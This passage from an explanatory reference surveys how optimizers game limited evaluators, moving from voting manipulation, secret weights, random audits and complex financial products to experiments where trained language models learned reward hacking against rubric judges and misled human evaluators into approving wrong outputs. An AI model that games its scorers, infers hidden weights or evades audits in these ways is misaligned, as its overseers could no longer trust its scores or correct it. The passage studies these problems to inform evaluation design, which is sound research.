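Now suppose the platform adds a third question and asks A whether she will sell at 2/3. When both values are high, she accepts, so trade happens then too. But if A's value is low, she no longer has an obviously dominant strategy. Selling at once gives her nothing. If she refuses, B may refuse as well, and she can then sell for a gain of 2/3. Or B may agree to sell, and then she must pay 2/3, including the fee, for an asset worthless to her. Whatever she does, a trade takes place, and the platform earns 1/3.

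Li and Dworczak assume only that traders avoid obviously dominated strategies. The platform's guarantee holds for every remaining strategy, so a more sophisticated trader, who would rule out more of them, cannot weaken it. In the models of Glazer and Rubinstein and of Jakobsen, by contrast, greater sophistication destroys the protection.

Guarantees like this are not always available. Li and Dworczak show that in single-item auctions, no complex mechanism is certain to earn the seller more than the best OSP one. The platform's profit also depends only on whether a trade takes place, which it can observe, while a reviewer cares about a program's true value, which she cannot. A complex scoring rule would give her a similar guarantee only if she could accept the worst program a system might still choose once it fully understood the rule.

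### Elections that are hard to manipulate

A manipulator may understand a rule perfectly and still need too much computation to exploit it. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly in voting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule always picks one winner, can elect any of three or more candidates and is not a dictatorship, then in some election some voter gains by misreporting her preferences.

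In a Borda count with four candidates, for example, each voter gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second, 1 to her third and none to her last. Suppose a voter prefers A, then B, C and D, and knows how the other three voters will vote.

| Candidate | Points from the other voters | Total if she votes A, B, C, D | Total if she votes A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7 |
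| C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B wins if she votes honestly. If she puts B last, her favourite wins.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how much computation a voter needs to find a ranking that elects the candidate she wants. A simple method works for many common rules, including the Borda count. She puts that candidate at the top, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping her choice from winning. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ranking would have worked.

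That method fails for the second-order Copeland rule, which resembles the tie-breaking rules of chess federations. Candidates score according to how many head-to-head contests they win, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving a candidate up the voter's ranking may now help a rival who beat that candidate, so the voter cannot fill the places one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that finding a successful ranking is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Counting the votes is still easy, so manipulating the result can take far more work than scoring it, which is what a limited evaluator would want.

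But NP-completeness describes the worst case. The proof builds special elections that encode a difficult logic puzzle, and ordinary elections may be much easier to manipulate. The result also depends on letting the number of candidates grow. With six candidates there are only 720 possible rankings, and a voter who knows everyone else's vote can try them all.

Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved a lower bound on how often some voter can gain by misreporting. If all combinations of rankings are equally likely and the voting rule is not close to one that nobody can manipulate, the share of elections with such an opportunity is at least one divided by a polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates. In related work, Mossel, Marcus Isaksson and Guy Kindler showed that a voter can find some of these opportunities by randomly reshuffling a few neighbouring candidates in their ranking, so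 computational difficulty cannot hide every opportunity. However, the guaranteed share can be very small, and real voters' rankings are not random.

### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured the difficulty of strategic voting directly. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and some polling information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest, and chose a ranking to submit. The researchers compared the networks with an ideal manipulator that knew every vote and always found the best ranking.

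The Borda count was easy to manipulate, even for fairly small networks. In two of the three kinds of simulated election, the networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Manipulating Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but this did not protect it in small elections.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. Both always elect a candidate who beats every other head to head, if there is one. In simulated elections where voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Whether a rule is safe may therefore depend on how voters' preferences are distributed.

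Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was fairly resistant to manipulation by the networks, but the ideal manipulator could gain more under it than under some other rules. A designer who had tested it only against the networks would have overestimated its safety. Similarly, as the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

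It is not clear how much of that gap comes from computation. The ideal manipulator had complete information and unlimited computing power, while the networks had neither. Some of the missed manipulations may have been impossible to find from polling information alone. An AI system that receives thousands of scores during training might overcome both limits.

### Why cryptography is different

Cryptography also relies on hard problems, but it works against very strong opponents because it uses problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst one. The cryptographer draws a key at random from an enormous number of possibilities and chooses a scheme for which nobody knows a much better attack than trying them all. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker whose computer becomes a million times faster gains the equivalent of about 20 bits. The designer can cancel that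 gain by making the key 20 bits longer, but a committee with six candidates has no similarly easy adjustment.

A cryptographic check can do this because it tests for something exact, such as whether two files are identical. A reviewer has to judge whether a program is good, and many different programs are. If her scoring rule approves some faulty programs, a system can find one by trying variations and watching the scores, because similar programs often get similar scores. An attacker can't search for a cryptographic key this way, because a nearly correct guess gives no sign that it is close.

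Cryptography can still help an evaluator keep a secret. A developer could write a set of tests, publish its cryptographic fingerprint and reveal the tests only after the system has submitted its program. Anyone could then check the tests against the fingerprint to confirm that she had not changed them, although this would not show whether the tests were good.

### Secret weights

Secrecy may protect an evaluator because a system that does not know which qualities will count has a reason to attend to all of them. Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between a program's speed and its security, and his reward equals the number of hours he spent on whichever quality his employer checks. If he knows she will check speed, he ignores security. If she tosses a coin to choose which to check after he has finished, spending all ten hours on speed earns him either 10 or nothing, while an even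 split earns 5 for certain. The average is 5 either way, so he prefers the even split only if he dislikes risk.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this kind of opacity in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier for him. Hiding the weights on the tasks makes him balance his effort, but it also exposes him to risk, for which the employer has to compensate him. They find that opacity is more likely to be worthwhile when

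- the employer needs both tasks done well, because each is worth little without the other;
- the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other;
- he strongly dislikes risk;
- the errors in measuring the two tasks are small or highly correlated.

The condition about risk is a problem when the worker is an AI system, because standard training methods increase average reward and so give the system no reason to prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. (This argument and the calculations that follow are this reference's own.) If the system finds speed slightly easier to improve than security, training will push it towards speed alone, just as it would if the developer had published equal weights. A developer could restore the incentive to balance the two by making each further improvement in the same quality earn less, but that would work just as well with published weights.

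Scores also tend to reveal a fixed set of secret weights. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of two features. An output with features of 2 and 1 scores 8, and an output with features of 1 and 3 scores 9. Only weights of 3 and 2 fit both scores. In the same way, a system can recover ten hidden weights from ten exact scores if it knows the features of each output and no output's features are a linear combination of the others'. Random noise only delays this, because averaging a hundred scores of the same output cuts the typical error to a tenth. The system doesn't have to solve any equations, because training rewards it for moving towards the features with the largest weights, even if it never represents those weights.

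The developer could draw new weights for every output. The system could not then predict the next draw from earlier scores, but it could still learn the average weights, which determine its average reward. Secrecy therefore works best when a system receives few scores and has no other way to learn about the scorer. The second condition may be hard to meet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had made extensive efforts to learn how its scorer worked.

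### Random audits

A developer can also publish all of her rules and keep secret only which outputs will be examined closely. Suppose an auditor examines a random 5 percent of outputs and catches every fault in them. A faulty output brings the system an extra reward of *g* if it is not examined and a penalty of *p* if it is. Submitting one therefore changes the system's expected reward by 0.95*g* − 0.05*p*, so gaming has no expected benefit once *p* reaches 19 times *g*.

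That calculation assumes a perfect auditor. If he misses some faults, the penalty has to be larger.

| Share of faults that an audit catches | Chance of penalising a faulty output | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 50% | 2.5% | 39 times the gain |
| 10% | 0.5% | 199 times the gain |

False alarms raise the required penalty further, because they penalise honest outputs too. If an audit catches half of all faulty outputs but wrongly penalises one honest output in ten, the penalty has to be about 49 times the gain. If it penalises honest and faulty outputs equally often, no penalty is large enough.

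A more capable system is no better at predicting a fair random draw, especially if the developer draws only after the system has submitted its work. This makes audits harder to game than secret weights, which a system can learn. But a more capable system may be able to produce faults that the auditor does not recognise, which moves it down the table. Larger penalties can make up for this only if the auditor still catches some of those faults and the developer knows roughly how many he misses.

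Rare penalties are also hard for a system to learn from during training. With a 5 percent audit rate and an auditor who catches a tenth of faults, the system receives the extra reward for about 199 faulty outputs for every one penalized. If it produces a particular kind of fault only a few dozen times during training, it will probably never be penalized for it, however large the penalty is.

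## How a complex scoring rule can help a strong optimizer

A questionnaire with a hidden pattern can defeat a weak cheat, but extra complexity may also introduce mistakes into a scoring rule. The developer can word a new clause badly, and the reviewer can misjudge a criterion that is hard to apply. A strong system keeps searching until it finds mistakes that a weak one may never come across.

A complex scoring rule can help a strong optimizer only if a stronger search finds larger scoring errors and a more complex rule contains more errors worth finding. Either condition can fail while the other holds. The calculations that test these conditions are original to this reference.

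### How search finds scoring errors

Suppose all the programs a system can reach are equally valuable, and the reviewer's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The system submits the program with the highest score, which is the one she overrates most. If it compares 10 programs, she overrates its submission by about 1.5 on average, even though her errors across all the programs average zero. This rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 programs and 4.9 for a million.

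She loses nothing in this example, because every program is equally good. She can lose from selection when the programs' true values also vary, so the table assumes that they do, with the same normal distribution as her errors and independently of them. It compares a reviewer who makes the ordinary errors just described with one who scores 999 programs in 1,000 exactly right but overrates the remaining one by 10.

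| Programs compared | Value of the best program | Value submitted, ordinary errors | Value submitted, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

With ordinary errors, a stronger search always gives the reviewer a better program. But the gap between her program and the best one available also widens, from 0.45 to 1.42.

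When the reviewer's errors are rare but large, a stronger search can leave her worse off. A system that compares 1,000 programs has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that she overrates by 10, and it submits that program even if its true value is only average. A system that compares a million finds about 1,000 such programs and submits the best of them, so the true value of the submission rises again. A developer who checked this reviewer on a random sample of programs would find her almost perfect.

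A system has less to exploit when the reviewer's errors are correlated across programs. If the errors on any two programs have a correlation of 0.75, the expected largest error is half as big as with independent errors, because a system gains nothing from the part of the error that all programs share. If a million programs fall into 1,000 families and the reviewer makes the same error on every member of a family, the expected largest error is 3.2 standard deviations rather than 4.9. But when similar programs get similar errors, a system can also find overrated programs more easily by trying variations.

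Limits on the size of errors help too. If errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the expected largest error is 0.82 for 10 programs and 0.998 for 1,000, so a system gains almost nothing from searching further. A limited scoring scale does not guarantee limited errors, because a reviewer who can give at most 10 points still makes an enormous error if she gives 10 to a program that deletes the company's records.

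### When more criteria mean more gaming

Suppose a rule has *k* criteria, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. A criterion is flawed if a program can satisfy it without having the quality it is supposed to test.

Under some scoring rules, an optimizer needs only one flaw to win. A developer might approve a program if it passes the reviewer's tests, comes with a machine-checked proof, or differs only slightly from an approved program. Each criterion is a separate route to approval. If each of *k* criteria independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99^*k*. If the rule instead gives each criterion a weight of 1/*k*, a flaw in one exposes only that fraction of the score.

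| Criteria | Chance of a flaw, if one is enough to win | Expected share of the score open to gaming, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

Complexity therefore hurts the evaluator when one flaw is enough to win, but not when the criteria are weighted equally. In that case, extra criteria make the result more predictable. Suppose each criterion independently has a 1 percent chance of being exploitable. A rule with one criterion then has a 1 percent chance of exposing the whole score, while a rule with a hundred will probably expose some of the score, but usually only 1 or 2 percent of it.

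The one-flaw rule also produces the predicted difference between weak and strong manipulators. Suppose a weak system can examine only five randomly chosen criteria, while a strong one examines them all. The weak system has a 4.9 percent chance of finding a flaw whether the rule has 10 criteria or 100, so a developer who tested both rules on it would see no difference between them. The strong system's chance rises from 9.6 percent with 10 criteria to 63 percent with 100.

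A rule may also require a program to satisfy every criterion. If each criterion independently has a 1 percent chance of being flawed and two of them test the same quality, a program can get away without that quality only if both are flawed, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. If 100 criteria each test a different quality, there is a 63 percent chance that some fault can get through. Extra criteria therefore protect the evaluator when they test the same quality, provided their flaws are independent. A reviewer who has the same blind spot when applying both criteria gains little from the second.

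The 1 percent chance of a flaw may not stay fixed as criteria are added. A reviewer with ten minutes has a minute for each of 10 criteria but only six seconds for each of 100. If haste raises the chance of a flaw to 5 percent, the expected share of the score open to gaming under equal weights also rises to 5 percent, and the chance that at least one criterion is flawed rises to 99.4 percent. Adding criteria that are hard to apply can therefore make the score easier to game under either structure, even if adding easy ones would not.

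### Hiding bad assets from a buyer

In finance, the limited evaluator may be a buyer who has to price a better-informed seller's product. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) shows how the seller can hide bad assets in such products. If a conjecture in computer science is true, no buyer with realistic computing power can detect them, even one who can see exactly what each product contains.

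Making a puzzle can be much easier than solving it. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 takes far less time than working back from that number to its two factors. In the model by Arora and colleagues, a seller uses this kind of difference in difficulty, which also protects cryptographic secrets, against the person judging his product.

A bank holds mortgages sorted into classes, for example by borrowers' credit scores and locations. In some classes, called "lemons", every mortgage defaults, and in the others each mortgage has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, while the buyer knows only how many there are likely to be. The bank packs the mortgages into many products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its mortgages default. These products are simplified versions of collateralized debt obligations, which played a large part in the financial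 crisis of 2008.

Suppose each product contains 100 mortgages and pays unless more than 65 default (the numbers are invented). If the bank distributes the mortgages at random, a typical product might contain 5 lemons and would fail less than 1 percent of the time. A product with 30 lemons would fail about 45 percent of the time. The bank therefore does best by concentrating the lemons in some of the products. The others end up with fewer lemons, but this hardly raises their value because they were already nearly safe. Arora and colleagues call the products loaded with lemons a "boobytrap".

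A buyer with unlimited computing power would not be fooled. He could check every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any set turned up too often in some group of products. He could refuse to buy if he found such a cluster, because random packing would almost never produce one. But if 50 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 10^85 sets to check.

To argue that a buyer has no quicker method, Arora and colleagues rely on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one in which somebody has planted an unusually dense cluster. Nobody has proved this conjecture, although researchers have proposed a cryptosystem based on it. It is also more specialised than the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution.

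Selling mortgages in bundles largely protects buyers from the bank's private knowledge if the bank packs the bundles at random. But if the bank tampers with the packing in a way buyers can't detect, the bundles can cost buyers more than the total value of the lemon assets.

The bank's advantage comes from knowing which classes are lemons rather than from search. Once it knows that, packing the products is easy, so it does not need to be a strong optimizer. The complexity is also in the product rather than in the buyer's pricing rule. For the reviewer, the equivalent is a tangled program rather than a long rubric. A similar problem arises in debates between AI systems when one of them builds an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

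In a longer working paper with the same title, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) warn that historical data may never confirm the theory. There is no public record of firms' derivative trades, and in some versions of the model a buyer could not prove tampering even after losing money. The researchers also find designs that prevent tampering in their simple setting, so a buyer who can dictate the form of the product may not need the computing power to inspect it. Similarly, a reviewer could accept only programs written in a form she can check.

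### Complex products for ordinary savers

Banks have also sold households complex products called retail structured products, whose return follows a formula usually linked to share prices. In 2007, the French bank Crédit Agricole sold more than 2 billion euros of one called Jayanne 4. After eight years, investors were to get their money back plus the larger of two amounts. One depended on how many years the worst of four share indices spent at or above its starting level. The other was the average growth of the whole basket of indices, measured every six months and capped at 100 percent. Investors earned 1.8 percent a year.

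In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) used a text-analysis program to count the features in the formulas of 53,541 such products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period. The table shows what was associated with each additional feature, after controlling for characteristics such as the year and country of sale.

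| Outcome | Change per extra feature, in percentage points a year | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate (the return in the best case) | +0.29 | 26,352 |
| Bank's undisclosed markup | +0.34 | 141 |
| Return that investors actually received | −0.40 | 5,282 |

The average markup was 0.76 percentage points a year, so an increase of 0.34 points is large. The estimate of that increase comes from a small sample, because Célérier and Vallée had to estimate what each product cost the bank to provide, and they did this only for products linked to one European share index and issued in July 2009 or October 2010. The estimate for investors' returns is also uncertain, because the working paper gives the loss as 0.58 points in its text but 0.40 in its regression table.

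Célérier and Vallée think banks are more likely to use complexity to attract people looking for high returns than to give households the mix of risk and return they want. Products became more complex when interest rates fell, which is when a high headline rate stands out most. Savings banks, which mainly serve households with low and middle incomes, sold products with 0.24 more features than commercial banks did, and those households seem unlikely to have the most intricate preferences about risk. But private banks, whose clients are usually wealthy, also sold products with 0.20 more features than commercial banks did, so unsophisticated buyers were not the only ones sold complex products.

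Because banks chose the features and the markup together, these correlations do not show that adding a feature to a given product would make it worse for the buyer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan and colleagues, 2023) models a designer who chooses how good a product is and how hard it is to evaluate. In this model, products become more complex but also better when the designer's interests move closer to the buyer's. They become more complex and worse when demand rises or designers face less competition.

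Some complicated products do seem to have helped households. Célérier, Sodini and Vallée (2023), in *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?*, studied Swedish products that guaranteed investors' capital. The growing use of these products between 2002 and 2007 was associated with higher expected returns on households' portfolios, especially for people who had been reluctant to take risks.

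The European evidence supports the claim about complex scoring rules less than it first appears to. If buyers judged products mainly by the headline rate, their scoring rule was very simple. Banks could raise that rate by adding conditions that made the best case less likely or the worst case more severe. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017), the published version of the study, describes complexity as a "by-product" of appealing to buyers who want high returns. On that account, sellers used complex products to exploit a simple scoring rule. In 2010, the French market regulator responded to the complexity of the products themselves by allowing no more than three features in those that put investors' capital at risk.

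### Rare cases in a large task space

A scoring rule can also fail because a task has more possible states than anyone can check. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models people and AI systems that exchange messages until they approximately agree about *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of a task's *D* possible states. In the version closest to practice, the participants have limited computing power and can learn only by evaluating particular states and sampling from one another's beliefs.

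Suppose a person thinks a dangerous state has a probability of one in a million, and an AI system gives it a probability of zero. Their beliefs are almost identical, but they would need about a million samples to have a good chance of seeing the difference. Nayebi proves a general version of this for "sampling-tree" protocols, in which participants estimate one another's expectations by repeated sampling. For any such protocol, there is a task and a pair of participants whose beliefs differ by at least ν and who need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send their first message.

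In the worst case that Nayebi constructs, ν is about *e*^−*D*, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 22,000 samples for 10 states and 485 million for 20. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the task space is large and participants can take only finitely many samples.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. The bound applies to one class of protocols and to beliefs Nayebi chose to make agreement difficult, so participants who can use known structure in the task may need far fewer samples. The proof also does not model a system that tries to exploit the rare state. A system that searched by the same blind sampling would need as many samples as the evaluator. To game the evaluator, it would need some advantage in finding the state, such as knowledge of its own program or a long series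 of scores that guided its search.

Nayebi uses a different bound to extend the conclusion to participants with unlimited computing power. He assumes, among other things, that each bit of a message can change the participants' relative confidence in two states by only a limited factor. The communication they need then grows roughly in proportion to *D*. Doubling the number of states would roughly double the communication, whereas in the worst case for sampling it would square the number of samples.

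Neither result depends on how many clauses the scoring rule has, so a simple rule applied to a huge range of situations is no safer. But Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, the communication needed to reach agreement grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives under any protocol, even with unlimited computing power. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating checks on the states where failure would be most dangerous.

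### Simple measures and what they leave out

People who favour complex rules reply that optimizers game simple ones too, by exploiting whatever the rules leave out. Bank regulators have had this argument for years. Kwak (2012) describes one side as wanting simple limits because they are easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other as thinking that a complicated world needs complicated rules.

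Haldane and Madouros (2012) make a well-known case for simplicity in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech Haldane gave while in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England. They trace the growth of the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The 1988 accord was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five levels of risk. The 2010 version had 616 pages, and a large bank might have to make several million calculations to apply it. Haldane and Madouros argue that so much detail gives banks almost unlimited room to find favourable treatment.

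One study compared a simple and a complex measure of a bank's safety. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. The complex measure, the risk-weighted ratio, gives riskier assets more weight in the total. Of about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the other banks, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

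The result was reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure at conventional levels of significance, and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk may be easier to measure in small banks. Or the leverage limit that American banks already had to meet may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, since a leverage ratio treats a risky loan and a safe one alike. If the second explanation is right, the leverage ratio became less informative because banks had adapted to it.

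The result for large banks is also weaker evidence because many of them had to meet a risk-weighted requirement but no leverage limit. Leverage may have predicted well because banks had little reason to game it. The comparison therefore shows which measure was more informative under the existing rules, but not which would stay more informative as a target. Simple rules can be gamed too, as banks showed when they learned to exploit the five broad categories of the 1988 accord.

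Besides being longer than the first, the later accords allowed banks to use their own models to calculate some of the risk weights, so the banks supplied part of their own score. A regulator who shortened the rules but still accepted those calculations would still let banks influence their scores. A developer would have the same problem if she asked an AI system to write the tests for its own program.

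Haldane and Madouros also argue that, even without gaming, a rule with many estimated weights may fit past cases well and predict new ones badly. They tested this by estimating models of bank failure from random samples of American banks and then predicting which of the other banks would fail. With samples of 100 banks, a model that combined five kinds of indicator did worse than any of those indicators alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a measure of liquidity alone. A developer who fits the weights of a long rubric to a small number of human ratings runs a similar risk, and her rubric will contain errors before any system starts to look for them.

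The speech did not settle the policy question. Rehm writes in *U.K.'s Haldane* that readers widely misunderstood it. Editorial writers at the *Wall Street Journal* took it to mean that regulators did not need more examiners, while an economics blog took it to mean that governments should break up the big banks.

The criterion model can represent both sides of the argument, though this extension is also this reference's own. Suppose 100 qualities of a program matter equally, and the rule tests *k* of them with one equally weighted criterion each. A system can neglect a quality without lowering its score if the rule omits that quality or tests it with a flawed criterion. The table shows the expected share of qualities the system can neglect. In the last column, each added criterion leaves the reviewer less time for the others, so each has a *k* percent chance of being flawed.

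| Qualities tested | 1% chance of a flaw in each criterion | Chance of a flaw rises with the number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.1% | 91% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% |

If the chance of a flaw stays at 1 percent, the developer should test everything. If that chance rises as in the last column, she does best with 50 criteria, and testing everything is even worse than testing ten qualities.

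A system needs little skill to exploit an omission, because training tends to shift effort away from qualities the rule does not score. Exploiting a flawed criterion takes more search. A long rule may therefore work well with a weak system but lose its advantage over a short one as systems improve. One lasting benefit of the short rule is that the developer can list the qualities it is known to omit and check them in random audits, whereas she does not know which criteria in the long rule are flawed.

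## Experiments with people and rubrics scoring optimized outputs

The calculations above use assumed values for the size of an evaluator's errors and how often a system finds them. Researchers can measure the combined effect by training a system against a limited scorer and then having a better judge assess the same outputs. If the limited scorer's ratings rise and the better judge's do not, the system has probably found outputs that the limited scorer overrates.

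### Training on human approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues made this comparison with human evaluators. They trained two small language models, one to write programs and one to answer questions about long passages. They rewarded the first for writing programs that passed two simple tests. They rewarded the second using an automated predictor of human judgement, and tried two such predictors. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public choose between two models' answers. The other was trained on the judgements of people who had evaluated answers to this kind of question without a time limit.

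Thirty-five readers and ten students then judged outputs on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. Answer keys and full test suites showed which outputs were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
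| Reading, ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. For the model trained on public preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example, reports a 1.8-point drop. With the task-specific ratings, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, which was 50% because each question had two answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from the model failing on different questions.

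The evaluators were still careful. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a faulty program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some faulty programs passed all of an evaluator's tests, even though the training had not used those tests.

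As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and did not vary the evaluators' ability, so it cannot show whether a stronger system would mislead people more or a better evaluator would be misled less. The 2026 experiments below extend it to longer scoring rules and several model sizes, but they use AI models instead of people, both to score outputs during training and to check them afterwards.

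### Judges' errors and rubrics' omissions

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so developers often train systems against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In the criterion model above, a system can exploit either a flawed criterion or a quality that the rule omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

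Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In some runs a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics, and in others a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B, did. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three leading models rejected.

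| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Most of the new credit given by the weak judge was eventually undeserved, while the undeserved share showed no upward trend with the strong judge. The medical models were also scored on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

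Using a more accurate judge did less to fix problems caused by what the rubrics omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

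The rubrics may explain this pattern. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent depended on avoiding something or on the judge verifying that a claim was true. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might be bloated or subtly false. Even so, the strong judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

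These figures depend on three AI models as the final check. The models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they may make the same mistakes as the judges they are checking. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of subject and judge only once.

### Adding up easy and hard criteria

Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more points than reminding them to drink water, although it is much harder to get right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to this. Its experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, trained three times under each condition. An AI judge from another company scored the medical answers on "coverage", using detailed criteria written for each question, and on "appropriateness", using physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

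The researchers kept the wording of the training criteria fixed and changed how the judge turned them into a reward.

| How the criteria produce the reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Judge scores each criterion, then adds | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| A group of criteria counts only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
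| Judge reads the whole list and gives one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training with the usual method of adding up criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. Length was not the main cause of the drop, since training with a lower length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1.

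The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward required all the criteria in a group to be met, naming an item no longer raised it.

Long rules with equal weights looked fairly safe in the criterion model, but that model assumes that every criterion is equally hard to satisfy. If some are much easier than others, a system can neglect the hard ones and make up the points on the easy ones, even when no criterion is flawed.

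Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single score for the whole list recovered nearly 40 percent. Strict grouping may not be necessary, because a version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well as the strict version. The rest of the loss may come from omissions of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Some loss may also be hard to avoid, because the untrained model's cautious answers scored well on appropriateness but met few of the detailed criteria.

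In this comparison, additive scoring lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, where the criteria often require a specific derivation, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

The science results also show how unreliable AI judges can be. Two AI judges compared answers from before and after training, and neither judged with a rubric. One preferred the answers from before training in about 1 percent of pairs, and the other did in 90 percent. In medicine, both usually preferred the answers from before training, in 66 and 94 percent of pairs.

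### More criteria

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model research each question, write a rubric for it and then train on the rubrics. They compared four rubric lengths by average scores on research tasks and on exams in expert subjects.

| Criteria in each rubric | Research tasks | Expert examinations |
|---|---|---|
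| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

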